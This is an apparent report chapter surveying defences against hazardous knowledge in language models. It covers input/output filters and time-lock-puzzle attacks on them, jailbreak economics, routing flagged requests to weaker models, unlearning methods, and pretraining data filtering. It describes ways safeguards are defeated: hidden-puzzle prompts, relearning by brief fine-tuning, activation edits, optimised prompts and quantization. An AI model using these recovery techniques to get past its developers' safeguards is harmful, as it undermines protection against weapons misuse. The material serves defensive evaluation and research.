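*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a filter normally has less computing power than the model it guards. If the filter had as much, the operator could use it in place of the model, but would then have to worry about whether the filter was safe. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of time to solve.

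A small example shows how such a puzzle works. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77, and ends with 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. This shortcut saves little work with 77. But if the number is the product of two enormous primes and the puzzle requires billions of squarings, the person who chose the primes can find the answer quickly, while everyone else, as far as mathematicians know, has to do the squarings one after another.

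Ball and colleagues prove that an innocent-looking prompt can hide a harmful request behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Any filter that runs too briefly to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones.

According to the theorem, models with this weakness can exist. The researchers construct one that looks for puzzles and solves them. They admit that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone used them, citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The warning is fair, but a developer has little reason to build a model that acts on hidden puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about the filters in use today.

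They also prove that answers can be harmful in ways that no efficient filter can detect, even a filter with more computing power than the model. The proof depends on harm that nobody can recognise from the text, such as the distant effects of a complicated business plan. It applies less well to weapons instructions, which an expert can usually recognise.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters that check only a model's inputs and outputs can't make it safe. Their proofs don't cover probes, which read the model's internal state. If a model unlocked a hidden request, its activations would presumably contain some trace of it. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out methods based on internal representations, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee that such methods work reliably.

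### Making attacks slow and expensive

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it would notice them before anyone used them widely.

This is a reasonable standard for a threat that depends on many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model, only as an illustration, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers for all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a method that works on one step may work on the next. The attacker can also look for missing answers elsewhere.

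The main objection is that an attacker has to find a jailbreak only once. Finding it may take an expert 30 hours, but anyone who reads about it online can then use it in minutes. The standard therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that looks at single conversations would miss. It also charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears. This is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but legitimate users also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake.

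Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks partly by how easily other people could obtain the method, how much work they would need to use it, and how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. On the last measure, a jailbreak becomes less serious once other public models can do the same thing.

Fable 5 soon provided a test of this approach. Three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method in over 99% of cases, and restored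 access on 1 July. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding tasks more often.

Anthropic could fix the problem in less than three weeks because it didn't have to change Fable 5. But somebody had reported this jailbreak, and criminals or governments that find one have good reason to keep it secret.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, they usually send it to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, whereas people who ran into ChatGPT's blocked names saw only an error.

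Routing makes false alarms less harmful, because a student who asks a harmless question about viruses still gets a competent answer. The developer can therefore flag far more requests. The earlier classifiers looked for a narrow range of weapons requests, while Fable 5 initially rerouted almost all questions about biology, along with many requests related to cybersecurity or to copying the model's abilities. Anthropic said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, which could mean up to 50,000 interrupted sessions in a million. The figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because sessions contain many exchanges.

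In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its rewritten biology rules had reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design often trigger a switch. The company advises against using the model for professional biology research. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the same applies to the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the researcher did not write can trigger a switch.

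The method works only if the weaker model lacks the abilities that make the stronger one dangerous. Fable's biology requests now go to Opus 5, which is better at biology than Opus 4.8 was. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 still can't carry out the long research projects that make Fable 5 dangerous, and has given Opus 5 its own safeguards. As models improve, the company has to reassess the weaker model with each generation or keep an older one running to handle these requests.

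Routing also makes a model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Others didn't run their private tests on the model because of the 30-day storage rule.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to models with looser biology safeguards. Glukhov and colleagues recommended this kind of access control in 2023, on the grounds that no filter could reliably judge a text by its content. A verified scientist and a terrorist may send the same request word for word, and a classifier that sees only the conversation cannot tell them apart. Verifying users can distinguish the two, but it doesn't stop a verified scientist who intends to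 cause harm.

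## Unlearning a trained model and testing what comes back

Classifiers leave hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, while unlearning tries to remove it from a trained model without retraining from scratch. The main evidence on whether unlearning works comes from researchers who applied it and then tried to recover the removed knowledge.

### Three ways to make a model forget

Most methods fine-tune the model on two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as general biology.

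Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable, by reducing

loss = average of log P(y | x)

where x is a prompt from the forget set and y is the answer that the model should lose. This loss has no lower limit. Halving a probability reduces it by the same amount whether the probability falls from 50% to 25% or from one in a million to one in two million. Training therefore has no natural stopping point, and a model that trains for too long ends up writing nonsense. To limit the damage, developers usually add a second term for the retain set. Ren and colleagues describe two common versions, one that trains normally on the retain set and one that penalises the model for departing from its original predictions there.

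Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adapts a technique that teaches a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. It uses only bad answers, which here means the text to forget:

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log(P/P₀))

P is the probability that the model now gives the text, P₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)). NPO initially pushes the probability down as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as P falls, at a rate that depends on β. If β is 1 and P has fallen to a hundredth of P₀, the push is about 2% as strong as at the start. The model therefore deteriorates much more slowly than under gradient ascent. Other preference-style methods also train the model to give a different response, such as "I don't know".

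Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations. It reduces

loss = average of ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, and h₀ for those at the same layer of the original. The direction u is random and fixed throughout training, and c sets how far to push. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were, and α balances the two terms. When a hazardous topic comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the model tends to write gibberish.

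Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced the random direction with one linked to positive feeling in their model. The model's score on hazardous questions still fell almost to the level of guessing, but the model also became worse at recognising negative sentences. It labelled 82.5% of them correctly before unlearning, 77.1% after unlearning with a random direction, and 43.9% after unlearning with the positive one. A developer could use this effect, for instance, to make the model refuse politely instead of writing gibberish. Someone could also use it to slip in a bias that tests of the forgotten topic alone would not reveal.

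### Harry Potter, invented authors and weapons questions

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget J. K. Rowling's books. They estimated what the model would have written if it had never been trained on text about Harry Potter, and then trained it to write that. For example, the model might be trained to complete "Harry's best friends are" with two ordinary names instead of Ron and Hermione.

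This was a realistic test because the model had learned about Harry Potter from many sources during its main training run. But it measured forgetting by the model's replies to particular prompts, and Aengus Lynch and colleagues showed in 2024 that other prompts worked better. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that Lynch's team recovered information in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions.

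TOFU, a 2024 test, uses invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about these authors, then try to make it forget some of them while remembering the rest. The model can't have read about the authors elsewhere, so the researchers know exactly what it learned about them and from which text. They can also train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten, whereas training one that never saw Harry Potter would be far too expensive. To measure damage, they ask the model about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

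The drawback is that the model learns about the authors through brief fine-tuning, which may leave shallower traces than years of web text. Ren and colleagues add that TOFU's retain set closely resembles its forget set, which reduces the damage from unlearning. A developer who receives a real deletion request may not have such well-matched text. A model can also pass the test while retaining some of what it was meant to forget. In one study Ren and colleagues describe, a model that had unlearned TOFU authors by gradient ascent gave wrong answers to the full questions but could still answer correctly when given only part of a question.

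WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge closer to what worries AI developers. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published it and RMU together in 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and a smaller number about chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%.

The multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. Picking the right option is easier than writing out a procedure, and much easier than noticing what went wrong in a laboratory. A low score can also mislead, because a model that writes gibberish may still contain the answer. Researchers therefore often ignore what the model writes and check which of the four answer letters it gives the highest probability. Deeb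 and Roger found that some questions test skills rather than knowledge and others share the same underlying fact, so they removed these before their own experiment.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost the date should have the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. They write this as

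I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained model's weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the study looked for traces of the facts instead. It used facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of different events. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was made to unlearn all of them, then retrained on four-fifths (628 questions) and tested on the rest (157). Retraining could not teach the model the remaining facts, but it could make them accessible again if unlearning had only suppressed them.

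They compared the unlearned model with the original after both had gone through the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

This comparison matters because retraining also gives a model practice at the question format. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested: gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. This held for historical dates, general knowledge and WMDP questions when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

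The rate slightly exaggerates the recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back the historical dates.

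The results were different for birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. This is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining. The researchers used only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that tests like TOFU can make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from the main training run.

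To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained some. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. But the test can't prove that unlearning removed the knowledge, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

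### Recovery from ten examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning protects a model better than refusal training. They used Zephyr-7B, another small open-weight model, which scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before treatment. They compared an RMU version of the model with versions they had treated with NPO or refusal training on the same topics, and tried several ways to recover the knowledge.

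| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After cancelling part of the treatment's effect on the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With a specially optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The ten texts came from material the model was supposed to keep, which by design excludes the hazardous knowledge in the test. They could not have contained the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so the answers must already have been in the weights. The third row is even stronger evidence of this, because Łucki and colleagues got those results without any further training.

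RMU, the method designed for hazardous knowledge, was the easiest of the three to reverse. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU reduced it by only one point. These results support the researchers' conclusion that unlearning, like refusal training, mainly obscures knowledge.

With the optimised text, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The recovered test scores show that the knowledge survived, but they are weaker evidence of how much practical help an attacker would get.

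Some attacks can't show that knowledge survived unlearning, because the attack itself can supply the information. A specially searched-for prompt can do this, as can the attacks Ren and colleagues describe, which feed a model optimised numbers in place of words. Fine-tuning on the forget set can also teach the knowledge again, whereas fine-tuning on ten unrelated texts can't.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

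Compressing a model can also restore unlearned text, even though compression adds no information. People often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model will run on a cheaper computer. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.36 to 0.38 and the nearest permitted value to both is 0.4, rounding erases the change.

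*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that had apparently forgotten its target text. Compressing the model by rounding its weights brought its retention of that knowledge back to about 89%. Unlearning usually makes only small changes to the weights, to preserve the model's other abilities, and rounding erases small changes.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which presents a newer unlearning method, reports that unlearning is still generally weaker under four-bit compression than under eight-bit. Someone who compresses a downloaded model to fit on a laptop might therefore restore hazardous knowledge by accident.

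### Defences from 2026

Newer methods try to make unlearning last. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, first looked for the reason that it fails. A model's activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, which many different texts share. Existing methods mainly change the activations along these dominant directions, and relearning quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k is about

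1 − e^(−c × σₖ² × T)

where σₖ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If c × T is 1, relearning reverses 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 3, but only 3% along a direction with a variance of 0.03.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the calculation and concentrates on the others. They combined it with earlier methods and tested it as Deeb and Roger did, by retraining the model on some questions and testing it on others. One of those earlier methods, MLP Breaking, pushes the output of part of each layer away from its original value. Another, CIR, filters the dominant directions out of each weight update.

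| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP cybersecurity score after unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | Not applicable | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU and MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row shows the most encouraging result among these papers. After relearning, the model still scored not far above guessing, and it had lost almost none of its general knowledge. The same combination kept the biology score to 26.4%, compared with 49.8% for RMU. MCU contributed little when added to RMU alone, so the improvement depends on the combination. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the combination resists jailbreaks or compression. A different kind of retraining might also recover more.

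A model may resist relearning simply because it has become worse at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that methods with similarly low relearning can differ substantially in how well the model still learns new tasks. It proposes a method that applies the same update to the unlearned model and to a frozen copy of the original, then trains the two to give matching predictions on material the model should keep. Preserving the ability to learn new tasks matters most for open-weight models, since many people download them to fine-tune them.

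Other recent methods have clearer weaknesses:

- *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that scores very well on TOFU, but it loses ground when someone fine-tunes the model on the forgotten text.
- The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearns TOFU authors more slowly than gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model retrained without those authors.
- *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares methods for models that also process images. Training on "I don't know" resisted recovery best, with attacks succeeding only 8.79% of the time, but the model's average score on general tests dropped to 35.12.
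- Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report strong resistance to several attacks, including relearning. They were removing abusive language from models of up to about two billion parameters, though, and abusive language is a different target from hazardous knowledge.

An unlearning method may also work on one model and fail on the next. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combined forgetting and general ability into a single score between 0 and 1. RMU raised the score of Mistral 7B from 0.28 to 0.40 and that of Olmo 3 7B only from 0.27 to 0.28, and left Llama 3.1 8B at 0.29 and Qwen2.5 7B at 0.30. Their own method beat RMU on three of the models but scored zero on Llama. Xiao and colleagues did get RMU to work on the same Llama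 model, but its MMLU score fell by 12 points. A developer can't rely on published results for a different model, and has to repeat the unlearning and the tests on its own model.

### Fewer answers, the same knowledge

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Ronchetti wanted to stop models from helping with attacks without losing their help with legitimate work that uses the same vocabulary, such as defending computer systems. The paper shows that two measures of success can give very different results.

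The method begins by running harmless requests through the model and recording the activations in the last quarter of its layers. It then finds the directions that account for 95% of the activity there. These took up only about 8% of the available dimensions, which left plenty of room for changes elsewhere. If the columns of V are those directions, the matrix

P = I − VVᵀ

removes them from any activation. In a simple case with two coordinates, where harmless requests use only the first, P turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). The method then applies gradient ascent to text about hacking, but the change it makes to the model can respond only to what is left after P. Activations that lie entirely along the harmless directions become zero, so the change has no effect on them.

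Unlearning worked well by one measure on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The model complied with 93 of 519 hazardous requests (17.92%) before unlearning and 8 (1.54%) afterwards, a reduction of 91.4%. It still answered all the matching harmless requests.

The WMDP cybersecurity score fell only slightly, from 49.32% to 48.01%, or about 26 fewer correct answers out of 1,987. The model had become much less likely to help but could still pick out nearly as many correct answers. Ronchetti points out that someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few possibilities could still ask the model which one was right.

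Results from other models suggest that the method strengthens a tendency to refuse that a model already has. The training contained no examples of refusals, yet Qwen began to refuse more often, while SmolLM3-3B, which had almost never refused before, still rarely did. On Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score did fall, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Every configuration that removed much hazardous knowledge also removed general knowledge.

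The method still helped, but much less than in the headline result, when a harmless question and answer came before the hazardous request. Qwen then complied 15.8% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the original model.

Ronchetti also reports that 100 steps of relearning did not restore the WMDP score. This is very weak evidence of resistance, because the score had fallen by only about one percentage point, a margin Ronchetti acknowledges is narrow, and there was little to recover. The 91.4% reduction is a real improvement in refusals, but a company that cited it as evidence of removed knowledge would mislead its customers.

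### Models that users cannot modify

Many of these attacks require access to the weights. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't round its weights, alter its activations or fine-tune it. Li and colleagues designed RMU with such users in mind, as Łucki and colleagues acknowledge. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model doesn't reproduce the unwanted knowledge under expected conditions of use.

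This is a good defence of unlearning as an extra layer of protection. If a classifier misses a dangerous request, an unlearned model may still give a useless answer. Unlearning also had one advantage over refusal training in experiments by Łucki and colleagues, who tried to read the answers to the biology questions directly from the model's intermediate layers. They succeeded 48.2% of the time after refusal training but only 31.8% after RMU. Less of the knowledge was active inside the model after RMU, even though it remained in the weights.

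But users without access to the weights can still recover some of what a model has supposedly forgotten. Deeb and Roger cite work in which handwritten jailbreaks got past RMU, which had resisted many automated ones. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised text to the prompts, without access to the model's parameters. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) concludes that a good score on ordinary questions does not show that a model will resist adversarial questions or questions in other languages. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes a simpler check, sampling the model's answers at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Developers should test for all of this before relying on unlearning in a hosted product.

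Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. This is another problem for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A customer who only wants a model that writes better sales emails might bring back knowledge the developer thought it had suppressed, leaving the company to rely mainly on its output filter.

Unlearning can also hinder legitimate users more than a filter does. A virologist who asks an RMU model about a suppressed topic may get gibberish, with no explanation and no weaker model to answer instead. To give approved researchers full access, the developer would have to keep the weights from before unlearning and protect them from theft.

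The defence fails completely once the weights are public. Of the methods here, only the combination tested by Xiao and colleagues kept scores on real hazardous-knowledge questions close to chance after relearning, and it has not yet been tested against the compression that people routinely apply to models they download. Until a method withstands both relearning and compression, a developer who plans to publish a model has more reason to keep hazardous text out of its training data than to try to remove the knowledge later.

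## Training without hazardous knowledge

If a developer filters hazardous documents out of the training data, the model should have no hidden hazardous knowledge for later prompts or fine-tuning to expose. Finding those documents is hard because a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for any team to read.

### The two stages of Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough public test of this approach. The test targeted the knowledge behind the WMDP biology questions.

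The filter first checks each document for keywords. To build the keyword list, the researchers had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as examples of text a model should forget. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, an announcement by EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the project. Software then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms, without using an AI model, and approved the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two.

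Keywords can flag harmless documents, such as a poster that mentions pathogens while telling people to cover their coughs. The second stage therefore passes flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. The filter removes only the documents that the classifier rates as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

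The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final phase, on 50 billion tokens with more specialised material. One model was trained on all the data. For the two filtered models, the team used only the keyword stage on the web text and removed every document it flagged (8.42%). In the final phase, the team again removed every flagged document (9.36%) for the "Strong Filter" model, but used the classifier as well for the "Weak Filter" model and removed 4.96%. The models were otherwise identical, and the team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models to make up the difference.

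The researchers tested the models on WMDP biology questions in two formats, multiple choice and cloze. In the cloze format, the model doesn't see the options, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the text of each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on cloze. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up.

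General knowledge hardly changed, although EleutherAI reports a slight drop on MMLU for the Strong Filter. The drop is surprisingly small given that the filter discarded about one document in twelve, many of them harmless. EleutherAI concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

### 10,000 steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would come back by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Every model improved, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end. The circuit-breaking model returned to its old level after a small part of that training.

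Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Unlearned models had failed the same kind of test, so this result is good evidence that the filtered models never had the knowledge.

One attack worked better than expected. The researchers searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, and these changes also raised the filtered models' scores on other multiple-choice questions. They did not raise scores on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

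Resisting 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is a record for this kind of test, but that is still a small amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack needs about $50 of computing time and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. These estimates may be slightly low, since the filtered models hadn't fully caught up after 10,000 steps, but even several times as much would deter few serious attackers.

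The attacker's main difficulty may be getting the right text. WMDP, including its questions and collection of papers, cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would presumably take more expertise to assemble. However, nobody has measured how good the collection has to be. EleutherAI describes its models as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, and hopes this is enough against people with little data.

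### Hazardous text supplied in the prompt

A model can reason about a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert would need the abstract to answer. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

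Filtering training data has a serious limitation for chatbots that search the web, because the search can supply what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking helped, and models with both defenses resisted answering even when given an abstract that contained the answer.

That combination could work in a hosted product, where users can't alter the model. But someone who has the weights can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then paste in the text. None of the defences the researchers tested, alone or together, survived this attack.

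The open-book test measures a fairly simple skill, because the answer was always in the passage. A person trying to make a weapon would also need help with problems that no document describes, and a model without background knowledge might be less helpful with those problems. The test shows that filtered models can use hazardous text, but it doesn't show how much they could help a novice who supplied it.

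EleutherAI also suggests that filtering could let a company give everyone the same model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only when a vetted scientist is using it.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language. In earlier studies, Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data and then gave the models safety training. Against some attacks, the filtered models did worse than models that had seen the harmful text. Both teams suggested that a model may need to learn what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it.

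O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini's models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. A prompt containing examples of harmful answers could also lead the models to produce more.

They conjecture that filtering training data works against precise knowledge but not against tendencies, such as being rude or trying to comply with a dangerous request. A model needs a specific fact to state the year in which two countries signed an obscure treaty, and a developer can remove the few documents that contain it. But it needs only ordinary words and a general idea of how people quarrel to write an insult, and it can pick up that idea from novels or a few examples in the prompt.

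The conjecture fits the results so far, but the researchers present it as speculation, and no experiment has varied the type of target while keeping the model and the filter the same. If the conjecture is right, filtering can't replace refusal training, because a model that has no knowledge of a weapon may still answer a request for help building one. Its answer would probably be wrong, but a novice might not notice.

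### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic, a company with far more resources, got a smaller effect when it filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the full data.

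The headline result was a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured with WMDP questions. Accuracy actually fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or by 2.9 percentage points. A model that guesses gets 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one was 5.8 points above it:

(8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Measuring scores from chance is the right method, and by that measure the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the result is a weak guide to how filtering would affect a model with enough of it to help someone. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop.

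The experiment also suggests that a developer can't choose a filter from its score on artificial examples alone. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on test documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a measure that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team used it to recheck the smaller model's results. Models trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The likely reason is that real training documents differ from the artificial ones.

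Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore what their filter had removed.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. For example, an article about water-saving farms might mention food poisoning once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant words. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a test case they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

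The researchers compared two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking, like the goldfish loss, leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but ignores the model's predictions of them during training. Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

To find medical tokens, the researchers ran sample text through an existing language model and used a tool that splits its activations into thousands of features. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring words needed only a weaker activation to get the same label, so that the labels covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Labelling an entire training set this way was too slow, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels.

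The researchers express the result as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Token removal left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. That is a slowdown of about 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The exact 7,000 figure is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending a trend beyond the models they trained. By the usual rule that compute grows with the square of model size, their largest model took less than 1,000 times as much compute as their smallest.

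The filtered models gave much worse answers to health questions. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". On two medical exams, the models scored near chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in unrelated subjects stayed about the same.

An attacker can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which doesn't take 7,000 times as much computation. When fine-tuned on medical articles, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method. A document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

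Token filtering also made refusal training work better. When trained to decline medical questions, the token-filtered model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder because the words are familiar and only their use is harmful, so the result is consistent with the distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

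The method is sensitive to mistakes in the labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a small share of tokens, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

### Suppressing what the filter missed

The removed documents can also serve as examples of what not to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same medical test and filtered out documents containing a fifth of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical research articles a model with about 1 billion parameters needed to predict such articles as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

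| Treatment | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

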